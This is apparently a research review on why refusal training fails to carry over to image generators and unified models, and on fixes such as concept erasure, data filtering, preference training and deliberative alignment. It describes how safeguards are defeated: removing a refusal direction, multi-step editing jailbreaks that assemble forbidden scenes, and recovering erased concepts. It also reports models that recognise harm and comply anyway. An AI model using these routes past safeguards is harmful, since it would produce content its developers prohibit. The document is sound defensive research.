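In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described a failure that they called mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it can understand some kinds of request that the safety training never covered. In their examples, a model answered requests in an unusual encoding that it refused in plain English. Smaller models that could not decode the requests did not have this weakness.

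The following year, a team led by Xiangyu Qi found that refusal training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Later in the response, the model behaved much as it had before the training. Even a model without safety training became much safer when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, because it continued the refusal. The team called such training shallow. To fix this, they added training examples in which a response starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal.

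Peng and colleagues have since shown that whether a model responds safely can depend heavily on the first token of its response. They gave 630 harmful written requests to the language model Qwen2.5-7B and to two unified models built on the Qwen2.5 family, Tar-7B and Bagel. The combined probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal was 94% for Qwen, 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The share of safe responses fell in the same order, from 98% to 66% to 51%. These tests involved only text, so adding image generation had apparently weakened the language model's existing refusals.

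Also in 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how refusal works inside 13 open chat models. A language model's activity at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. Models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers removed the activity along that direction, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

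Later work complicates this account. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten vision-language models, which can read pictures but answer only in text. It found that about five directions were enough to capture text safety, and that an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, had a large effect on refusals.

### A picture has no opening words

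Once a language model has written "I can't", it usually completes the refusal. A plain diffusion model has no equivalent way to start a refusal because it can output only images.

Many unified models have the same limitation in practice. None of the open ones that Peng and colleagues tested ever refused an image request in words, although all of them could write text. They generate images through a separate procedure that cannot produce a written answer, so they cannot express a refusal there, however well they refuse in text.

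This limitation comes from particular designs, not from image generation itself. An autoregressive model that produces both text and images can start its response with either a word or a marker that opens an image, and refusal training could teach it to start with a word when a request is harmful. Nano Banana 2 evidently can answer an image request in text. A chat model can refuse on behalf of a diffusion model, and the diffusion model can itself learn to draw something harmless instead.

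Deciding at the start whether to refuse works best when the purpose of the request is already clear. When a user asks for the birdcage and the cat in separate messages, the system may recognise the problem only while it is generating the second picture. A language model can stop partway through its response and apologise, as Qi's team trained theirs to do. An image model that stops partway leaves an unfinished picture, and most have not been trained to give another response instead.

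### The safety examples were mostly text

Written examples of harmful requests are plentiful, but harmful pictures are harder to collect and sometimes illegal to possess. Models that read pictures therefore tend to inherit their safety from a language model and get little safety training of their own. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) makes the general point that a model learns the refusal boundary of its training examples along with their failures. If nearly all the examples are text, the model will probably recognise harm mainly by its wording. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, with pictures instead of unusual encodings.

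*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* supports this with tests on harmful input pictures. The researchers used the same nine editing instructions on 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the instructions with a harmful aim, and the rate was almost the same for safe and unsafe pictures. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as improving the quality, it refused only 24.2% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini were similar, at 81.6% and 22.4%. That model also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of attempts, although OpenAI's moderation service had given both the same risk score. The researchers suspect that certain keywords triggered the refusals.

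Their results combine blocks and refusals, so the pattern may reflect OpenAI's and Google's filters as much as the models' training. People may also disagree about whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, since a newspaper's picture desk might have good reason to request it.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence on words inside the models. They asked ten vision-language models for steps to carry out the activity shown in a picture. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for photographs and generated images of harmful activities, and from 61% to 100% when the picture showed the harmful request as writing. The models could read the words, which then triggered the refusals they had learned from text. The researchers needed at least 50 directions to capture safety for visual inputs, ten times as many as for text, and found only zero to nine neurons per model that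 specialised in visual safety.

The main evidence against this explanation comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Their work, from June 2026, shows that a refusal direction learned entirely from text can help a model refuse harmful pictures. Let h be the model's internal activity just before it answers. The researchers calculated the direction from two averages over written requests:

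d = (average h for refused requests) − (average h for answered requests)

They scaled d to a length of 1. The product h·d then measures how far the activity for a new request points towards refusal, and the researchers amplified that part:

new h = h + α(h·d)d

Here α sets the strength of the push. They then asked three vision-language models to caption safe and unsafe photographs. At most layers, the push made the models refuse more of the unsafe photographs than of the safe ones, although d contained no information from pictures.

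It also made them refuse many safe photographs. At one layer of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, the refusal rate for these was 96.4%. This happened because any picture shifted the model's activity towards refusal. Suppose that h·d is 5 for a bowl of pears and 6 for a caged cat. The formula pushes both towards refusal, so the model may decline to describe the pears. D'Incà and colleagues solved this by measuring the average activity for randomly coloured images and subtracting it before applying the formula. If that average corresponds to 5.5, the pears score −0.5 and the cat +0.5. Their finished method pushes only positive scores, so it would push the cat towards refusal but not the pears.

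With this correction, the method improved safety in five models without training on any harmful pictures. One of them, Qwen3-VL, refused 59.4% more often on a test of hostile video requests. So safety training on text carries over to images more than the models' ordinary behaviour suggests. The models had represented some of the harm in the pictures but used that information poorly when deciding whether to refuse. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because visual harm may be spread over many directions and still be partly represented along the one that controls refusal in text.

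However, these experiments concern pictures as inputs. The models answered in text, and the push worked by making the first word more likely to begin a refusal. A system that is about to produce a picture may have no first word to influence. The method also needs examples of refused requests to calculate an average, and the open unified models that Peng and colleagues tested never refused picture requests in words. One could take the direction from the same model's text mode, but D'Incà and colleagues did not test whether it would stop the model from producing an image. If the chat model and the image model are separate, pushing the chat model can only affect whether it passes on the request. If the request arrives in pieces, the harmful picture may not exist yet when the chat model decides.

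Peng and colleagues also found a case that the imbalance in training examples does not predict. Bagel gave safe results for about 64% of harmful requests for pictures, compared with 51% of those for text. In some cases it may draw too badly to do harm. It scored best on requests that would invade someone's privacy, which the researchers say could be because it cannot draw recognisable people. Sexual content is a more encouraging exception. Gemini allowed 65% of edits to safe pictures in that category but only 24% of edits to unsafe ones, by far its clearest response to what a picture shows. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* credits years of work on detecting sexual images, which suggests that better visual examples can narrow the gap.

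### One model knows the rules and another draws

In many products, the chat model has had extensive refusal training but the image model has had little or none. The image model is therefore poorly prepared to refuse harmful requests that the chat model misjudges or never sees.

Using one model for both text and images could help refusals carry over. OpenAI described the image generation it launched in 2025 as embedded deep in the architecture of GPT-4o and able to use all of the model's knowledge. If that knowledge includes why a caged cat is forbidden, the model should be able to apply it when generating images.

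Merging the language model and the image generator has not been enough so far. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which produces both text and images, responded harmfully far more often when editing images than when writing. The open unified models were less safe than the language models they came from, even in text. Their developers may have done little new safety training after the merger, so unified models may not be inherently unsafe. But the results show that refusals learned in text do not automatically extend to images, and may not even persist in text after the merger.

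A unified model may also fail to recognise that its own picture is harmful. Lee and colleagues asked models to judge their own outputs and compared the answers with those of the outside judges. Many of the leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. GPT-5 produced the safest outputs but also had low agreement. In other cases, models recognised that a request was harmful and carried it out anyway. Training would have to teach models both to recognise harm and to refuse when they recognise it.

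The best sign that a closer connection to the chat model can help comes from the thinking mode of Images 2.0. OpenAI found that 6.7% of the pictures this mode made from hostile prompts broke policy before any were blocked, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The company attributes the difference to training in safe completions, which would mean that specific training helped, not only access to the chat model's knowledge.

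### Harm can depend on the whole layout

A picture of a caged cat may differ from one of a cat in front of a cage only in whether the bars pass in front of the fur. An image model may not determine this until late in generation.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much arrangement matters by comparing pictures that different generators made from the same prompts, adjusting for differences between the prompts and the generators. Of the five aspects of quality they examined, structure and layout correlated most strongly with how useful a picture would be for its harmful purpose. The correlation was 0.43 overall and 0.53 for imitations of apps and websites.

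Presentation can also make a picture more harmful than the same content in words. Five people rated 100 generated pictures alongside written versions of the same material. They judged the pictures more useful for all five kinds of harmful purpose in the study, with the largest differences for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces. A forged receipt, for instance, is more persuasive than a typed list of the same items and prices, partly because it looks like a receipt. So even if a model's text refusals carried over perfectly to images, the model could still produce pictures it should refuse.

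Layout is less clearly the reason refusals fail, because harm in text also depends on how the parts fit together. A sentence from a set of dangerous instructions may be harmless by itself, but a language model can still refuse because it evaluates the request before it starts writing. An image generator could do the same whenever the prompt describes the whole scene.

Layout should matter most when the relation appears only in the finished picture, such as when a user combines two photographs. In UniSAFE, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.4 percentage points more often with compositions than with direct requests. But direct requests, which described the whole scene in the prompt, already succeeded 26.4% of the time, more than four times the rate for written requests for text.

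## Training the image model not to draw something

If refusals learned in text don't reach the image model, a company can train the image model itself. It can remove prohibited pictures from the training data, edit the trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, or train it to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones. Any resulting protection also covers prompts that developers send directly to the image model. The birdcage rule is hard to enforce with any of these methods, because there is no single thing to filter out or erase.

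### Filtering the training data

Filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data reduces unsafe output but leaves most of it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model, PRX-1.2B, on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. Each version made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts that sought unsafe content. A classifier judged 26.4% of the output unsafe when 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% when 1.2% were, and 16.6% when none were.

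The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. Training with the same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when the set held 7.9 million pictures, but 26.2% when it held one million. On safe prompts, only about 1% of the pictures from every version were unsafe, so filtering made a difference only when someone was trying to get unsafe pictures. Filtering had no measurable effect on general image quality.

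The model still drew unsafe pictures after they had been filtered out of its training data. The classifier might have missed some, so the researchers discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged and trained the model again. The rate of unsafe pictures fell only to 13.6%. Using real pictures instead of synthetic ones raised it to 23.1%. After ruling out other explanations, the researchers concluded that the model was probably composing unsafe scenes from things it had learned in safe pictures, but they did not test this directly. The measured rate also varies by classifier, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four for the model trained on filtered data.

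Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content. For hate and self-harm, the researchers found no significant relationship between the training data and the output. They suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas hatred or humiliation depends on how the elements of a scene relate. A caged cat is closer to hatred or humiliation in this respect, because it depends on how the cat and the cage are arranged.

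Changing the text encoder helped more than stricter filtering. When the model was trained on filtered data, 14.7% of its pictures were unsafe with CLIP, an ordinary encoder, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to redirect unsafe content towards safe equivalents. A successor, *ShieldCLIP* (2026), labels the text and the picture in each training pair separately as safe or unsafe, so that training can preserve whatever is safe and redirect whatever is unsafe. But these labels can't identify two elements that are safe separately but harmful together.

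Further training, even on harmless data, undoes some of the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered model further on a small set of attractive pictures that the classifiers had all rated safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including at drawing what unsafe prompts described.

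### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Filtering requires a company to retrain its model from scratch. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of an existing model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the concept's name and no pictures of it.

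Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and let p₀(c | x) be the probability that x shows concept c. ESD aims for a new model whose probabilities satisfy

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c | x)^η

The more clearly a picture shows a birdcage, the more the division reduces its probability. The number η sets the strength of the effect. Bayes' rule says that p₀(c | x) is proportional to p₀(x | c) / p₀(x), so taking logarithms gives, apart from a constant,

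log p(x) = log p₀(x) − η [log p₀(x | c) − log p₀(x)]

A diffusion model does not calculate these probabilities, but its noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log probability, with the sign reversed. Each term can therefore become a noise estimate. Write e₀(xₜ) for the original model's estimate for a picture with noise level t when it receives no prompt, and e₀(xₜ, c) for its estimate when the prompt is the concept. The target for the new model is

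target = e₀(xₜ) − η [e₀(xₜ, c) − e₀(xₜ)]

The expression in brackets is the difference the concept makes. ESD steers the model away from the concept by subtracting a multiple of this difference, which ordinary guidance would add.

To erase "birdcage", each training step starts from static and has the new model remove some of the noise with the prompt "birdcage", which gives a half-finished picture xₜ. A frozen copy of the original model then estimates the noise in xₜ twice, once without a prompt and once with "birdcage". Suppose that for one value in the picture these estimates are 0.2 and 0.5. The prompt raises the estimate by 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The program then adjusts the new model's weights to bring its own estimate for "birdcage" closer to this target. After 1,000 steps, the prompt "birdcage" should steer the new model away from cages.

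The derivation describes all the pictures a model might make, but the training step corrects only the model's response to the word "birdcage". How far the effect spreads depends on which weights are trained. Changing only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture confines the erasure mostly to prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for an artist's style. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, they change the other layers instead.

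They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, making ten versions, each trained not to draw one kind of object. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures generated from prompts for it, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. In the version trained not to draw churches, the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures, because the method tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

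Stronger erasure removed slightly more nudity but made the model much less accurate on ordinary objects. At η = 1, ESD removed 83% of nudity and reduced accuracy by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. Even the weaker setting removed more nudity than filtering the training data did. On the same 4,703 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, version 2.0 (trained on filtered data) produced 417, and the model erased at η = 1 produced 134.

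### Why composition makes erasure difficult

Erasure seems to face a dilemma when a rule forbids a combination:

1. A capable image model can combine things it knows how to draw, even in ways that its training pictures never showed.
2. It can therefore draw a forbidden combination as long as it can draw the parts and the relation between them.
3. To take away that ability, erasure has to remove a part or the relation.
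4. Permitted pictures use the same parts and relations.

If this is right, erasure either leaves the model able to draw the forbidden picture or damages its ability to draw permitted ones. If a company erased "birdcage", the model could no longer draw parrots in birdcages either. If it erased only the phrase "cat in a birdcage", the model would still have the concepts of a cat, a cage and being inside something. The same problem can arise with a single object, since a model from which zebras have been erased may still be able to draw a striped horse.

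The third step is the weakest. A model might keep the ability to draw a cat inside a cage but learn not to use it, much as a language model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The damage to permitted pictures might also be small enough to accept. Both possibilities need testing.

### Residual ability and collateral damage

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that erasure was incomplete and also made the model worse at drawing permitted objects. They wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car", and tested six erasure methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Before erasure, the model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. Afterwards, it still drew erased objects in roughly 23% to 35% of attempts and drew permitted ones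 in only 53% to 68%.

The damage was greatest for closely related concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that erasing a concept affects only a local region of related concepts, and used this to choose replacements that do less damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) includes a test that suits the birdcage company, in which erasing "cat" should also remove kittens and tabbies but leave lynxes, tigers and panthers. But the erasure methods it tested significantly damaged such neighbouring concepts.

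An erased object's properties, such as its color, can also move to a permitted object. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) describes a prompt for a yellow car and a green tree. After one method erased the car, the image showed a yellow tree. Counting refusals would not detect this failure.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of erasure methods. It used 17 variants to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested how well each resulting model combined objects, colours and positions in permitted pictures. The table shows eight of the variants, and its last two columns give the change in score from the original model.

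| Method | Nudity prompts made safe | All composition tests | Placing objects left, right, above or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +7.2% |
| RACE | 84.5% | −14.9% | −35.6% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −26.3% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −21.6% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −31.2% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −55.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −100% |

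Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing a concept and composing permitted pictures. In the extreme cases, EraseDiff could hardly compose anything, and two other methods often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. A model that drew only brick walls would never draw a caged cat, but it would also be useless for permitted pictures.

However, ACE and ResAlign-u removed nearly all the nudity with little or no loss in the overall score, so the trade-off is not inevitable. They lost more on the spatial test, the one closest to the birdcage rule. Nudity is also easier to remove than a relation between objects, because it has an appearance of its own.

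The comparison included two methods that use adversarial training, RACE and ADV. This training alternates between finding inputs that still produce the erased concept and adjusting the model so that they no longer do. ADV made every nudity prompt safe, but its composition score fell by more than a third. RACE did worse than plain ESD on both measures, though these ordinary prompts did not test resistance to attack, which RACE was designed for. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, an adversarially trained method called AdvUnlearn drew erased objects about 25% of the time, compared with about 33% for ESD, and damaged permitted objects to a similar degree. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that AdvUnlearn trains only against text. This is a serious gap when part of a request can arrive as a picture.

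### Whether erasure removes knowledge or redirects it

If a model draws a flowerpot for the prompt "birdcage" after concept erasure, it may have lost its knowledge of cages, or it may only have learned to avoid drawing them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to distinguish these cases. They applied seven erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and examined how the images changed as the erasure grew stronger. Some methods, including ESD, produced varied replacements, which suggests that the prompt no longer guided the model toward any particular concept. Others settled on one similar concept, which suggests that the prompt still guided the model toward the original concept but the model could no longer generate it.

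With all seven methods, the erased concept showed up in less than 5% of pictures when the prompt simply named it. But erased concepts can come back. Lu and colleagues found this with a wider set of tests, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found it after further training. The methods that removed a concept most thoroughly usually did the most harm to the model's other concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 70% to 75% of pictures from the four methods that mostly redirect, but in only 52% to 60% from the three more destructive ones.

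More recent work suggests that better training material can reduce this trade-off. The method in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) erases a concept using pictures as well as words, on the grounds that a name covers only some of the ways a concept can appear. In the paper's comparison of seven methods, this method had the lowest or joint-lowest failure rates and the highest score for preserving other concepts, 92% against 60% for ESD. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

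These older models were poor at composition even before anyone edited them. On one of the benchmarks that Komaei Koma and colleagues used, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 put two objects in the requested positions only about 3% of the time. A newer model should be much better at rebuilding a forbidden scene from its parts. Zhang and colleagues found that FLUX.1, a more capable open model, drew both concepts in 99.35% of their harmful combinations and avoided the unsafe result in only 1.57%. They also report that concept erasure helped only locally and could damage safe concepts. So newer models provide good evidence for the first two steps of the argument, but most measurements of collateral damage come from older ones.

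### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the third step of the argument. It introduces CoGFD, a method that tries to stop a model from drawing certain things together while preserving its ability to draw each one separately. A language model first lists other combinations with the same meaning as the one to be erased. For "kids drink wine", it might list "boys drink beer". A second language model then checks the list for mistakes.

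The image model then trains on these combinations and their parts. Let D measure how far its noise estimates for a prompt have moved from those of the original model. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ, training minimises

loss = α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The first term shrinks as the model's response to the combination changes, and the second grows if its response to any part changes. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. CoGFD calculates D only over the early steps of generation, when the model sets out the large shapes. When training used the first quarter of the steps, a score for how well pictures matched the forbidden combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the individual parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. When training used the last quarter, the score for the combinations fell only to 31.0.

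In another test, the researchers erased 100 pairings of an object with a painting style, such as a cat in the style of a sketch, then asked for the same objects in other styles. A classifier recognised the object in 93.7% of CoGFD's pictures, close to the original model's 98.8%, and in 47.5% of ESD's. In a test on ten harmful themes, the researchers trained on one combination per theme and tested on 99 others. CoGFD produced fewer inappropriate pictures than five older methods. All of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

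These results show that a model can lose the ability to draw a combination and keep most of its ability to draw the parts, but not that it can lose one relation between two objects and keep another. CoGFD treats a combination as several concepts appearing together, and its loss protects each concept only on its own. If the company used it to erase "a cat in a birdcage", nothing in the loss would protect the permitted picture of a cat beside a birdcage, which contains the same two objects. A developer could add such pictures to the second term, but would have to anticipate which ones need protecting.

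### Preference training on pairs of pictures

Preference training can show a model the exact difference between a permitted picture and a forbidden one. It grew out of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO needs some adjusting for diffusion models because the probability of a finished picture depends on every path that could lead to it from noise. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), Diffusion-DPO avoids calculating this probability by minimising an upper bound on the original loss, so the program can compare noise estimates one step at a time.

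Each example has a prompt, a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻. The program adds noise to both and measures how badly the model estimates it. Let E(x) be the error of the model in training and E₀(x) the error of a frozen copy. The loss is

loss = −log σ( −β { [E(x⁺) − E₀(x⁺)] − [E(x⁻) − E₀(x⁻)] } )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the expression in braces affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so that expression is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training reduces the error on the preferred picture by 0.1 and increases the error on the rejected one by 0.3, the expression becomes −0.4, and with β = 5 the loss falls to about 0.13. A model that estimates noise well for a kind of picture is more likely to draw it, so training makes the preferred picture more likely relative to the rejected one.

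To use this for safety, a developer needs pairs in which the preferred picture is safe and the rejected one is not. *AlignGuard* (2024), originally called SafetyDPO, creates these pairs automatically. A language model writes prompts for a range of unsafe concepts, then writes a safe version of each that changes the meaning as little as possible. For the birdcage rule, the two prompts might be "a cat in a birdcage" and "a cat beside a birdcage". An image model draws both. Refusal training for the image model itself then makes it more likely to produce the second picture than the first when it receives the first prompt.

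Such a pair of pictures can express a relation, which the name of a single concept cannot. But the pictures have to differ mainly in that relation. If all the caged cats sit in dim rooms, the model may learn to prefer bright rooms.

Training with this loss can also make the model worse at drawing permitted pictures, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. Suppose the error on the safe picture rises by 0.1 and the error on the unsafe one by 0.5. The expression in braces is again −0.4, so the loss is the same as before, even though the model has become worse at drawing both. The risk is greater when the two pictures share nearly all their content, as they must to isolate the relation. For example, making the model worse at drawing a cat inside a cage may also make it worse at drawing a cat beside one.

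*SafeCtrl* (2025) similarly argues that SafetyDPO changes the whole model and can affect safe parts of a picture. SafeCtrl instead uses preference pairs to train a separate module that finds the unsafe region during generation and suppresses only that region. This would suit a picture with a weapon in one corner. What the module should suppress in a picture of a caged cat is less clear, because neither the cat nor the cage is unsafe on its own.

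It is unclear how well preference training covers combinations of concepts that are missing from its preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers caught fewer unsafe pictures when they had not been trained on the pair of concepts involved, and an image model trained on a limited set of preference pairs may have the same weakness. Unlike a classifier, which only has to reject unsafe pictures, the image model also has to generate an acceptable alternative.

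### Unified models and image editors

Most of this research concerns diffusion models that start from a written prompt. *EAR* (2025), which adapts concept erasure to unified autoregressive models, says such methods are relatively scarce. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) says the safety of autoregressive image generation is still not fully studied. Its approach works on the codebook, the model's list of image tokens. This may work better for content with a distinctive look than for a relation spread over many tokens.

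Editing raises a further problem for erasure, because a model that no longer responds to the word "birdcage" may still receive a photograph of one and only have to preserve it. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that some layers of Stable Diffusion contribute to the features of a car whether or not the prompt mentions one, so changing the response to a word leaves part of the model's knowledge in place. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful combinations also appeared when models merged two safe pictures or added a safe concept to an existing picture. But an editor that could not reproduce a cage would also fail at harmless edits, such as brightening a photograph of a caged parrot.

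## Training the model to consider the finished picture before drawing

If a company removes an image model's ability to draw birdcages, the model can no longer draw a parrot in a cage. The company could instead leave the model able to draw both cats and cages, and train the system to work out what each request will produce before it draws anything.

An instruction eₜ turns the previous picture xₜ₋₁ into xₜ = G(xₜ₋₁, eₜ). A check that reads only the latest message judges eₜ. A system that considers the result writes a forecast x̂ₜ of what the edited picture will contain, then judges whether R(x̂ₜ) is 1 or 0. If the previous picture shows a cat next to an open birdcage and the user writes "put him in there", the forecast might be "a tabby cat inside a brass birdcage", which plainly breaks the rule. The number of earlier steps makes no difference, because the previous picture already contains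 their results.

The method can fail in three ways. The forecast may leave out the forbidden relation, the system may not recognise that the relation is forbidden, or it may recognise this and draw the picture anyway. If the system succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it stops only about 73% of prohibited requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Forecasting is also harder because the same request can produce different pictures. "Add a cat to the middle of the scene" could put the cat inside the cage in one picture and in front of it in the next. A chat model can reduce this uncertainty by specifying where the cat goes in the prompt it writes for the image model.

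### Asking the model to think twice

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*. They argued that existing safeguards focused too much on the latest message and too little on the picture it would produce. Their remedy, Think-Twice Prompting, adds an instruction to the user's request. Depending on the version, the model must describe the picture before making it, decide whether the picture is safe to make, or do both.

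The researchers tried each version on 40 multi-step cases that had succeeded against all four services they tested. The table shows the share of cases each version stopped.

| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

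Asking the models to describe the finished picture made almost no difference on OpenAI's two services, but asking them to decide whether to draw it stopped nearly every attempt on all four services. The models could evidently judge these requests but didn't do so unless asked. The results are much weaker evidence about the value of the description, because adding it to the decision stopped only about five more attempts out of 160, which could easily be chance.

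The question about safety may also have simply made the models more cautious. A model could have scored 100% by refusing every request containing the word "safe". The researchers cannot rule out this general caution because they did not add the same instructions to harmless requests and count the over-refusals.

The choice of cases probably also makes the method look more effective than it is. All 40 had succeeded before, so the attack success rate without the added instruction was 100% by selection, and some might have failed by chance on a second attempt even with no defence. In the wider collection the cases came from, only 19.3% of prompts asked for pictures without written slogans. A slogan is easier to forecast than a caged cat, because the model only has to put the words together and doesn't have to work out where the cat will be in relation to the bars.

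Wang and colleagues did not test the added instruction against attackers who knew about it and adapted, and newer models have since replaced the four they used. They also note that writing a description for every picture is inefficient. But the one-sentence instruction had a large effect on models that had failed every one of these cases, so it was worth testing whether training could produce the same behaviour without it.

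### Turning the prompt into trained behaviour

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to do this for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety examples.
2. It gives the model a set of requests together with the text of the relevant safety rules, and records the model's reasoning and answers.
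3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores these records, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the recorded requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the rules and reason from them without seeing them.
5. In a final round of reward training, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rule from examples of requests to refuse. This method teaches the rule directly, so the model has a better chance of applying it to a request unlike any in its training. OpenAI reports that its first reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

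The fourth step could turn Think-Twice Prompting into trained behaviour. While recording the examples, a company could add the birdcage rule and an instruction to describe the finished picture before drawing it, then delete both before training. The trained model should describe and judge each picture without being told to. However, OpenAI's published results are for models that answered in text.

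Deliberative alignment at first taught models to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues built on top of it, adds a third choice. The model can answer fully, give only the part of the answer that the rules allow, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reward training, one model scores how safe the response is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

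r = h × s

Invented scores for the request "a cat in a birdcage" show how this works:

| Response | Safety, s | Helpfulness, h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat inside the cage | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A cat with its head through the bars | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A cat beside the open cage, with an explanation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The safe completion gets the highest reward, and the forbidden picture gets none, however well the model draws it. But the borderline picture gets a higher reward than the bare refusal, so a model that can't find a good alternative may learn to draw borderline pictures instead of refusing. The developer therefore has to set the safety scores for borderline cases carefully.

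Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a language model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. However, it gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activities.

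This reward suits requests that arrive in pieces because it depends on the output, not on apparent intent. Applying it to pictures is difficult for two reasons. First, a written answer can stay general, but a picture has to show specific details, such as where the cat is. Second, in a series of edits, each safe completion becomes the starting point for the next request. A cat beside an open cage is one edit away from a cat inside it, so the system has to forecast the result again at every step.

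### Whether the reasoning affects the decision

Written reasoning may contribute less to safety than it appears to. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied open reasoning models from four families. They trained a simple predictor on a model's internal activity at the first token, before the model had written any visible reasoning, and could usually predict whether it would refuse. The predictor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refused and answered requests, was about 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Existing methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly increased over-refusal, and the models showed less sign of deliberation afterwards.

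If image systems work the same way, the model might decide whether to refuse before it forecasts the finished picture. The 94% that Wang and colleagues measured would then be due more to general caution than to the forecast.

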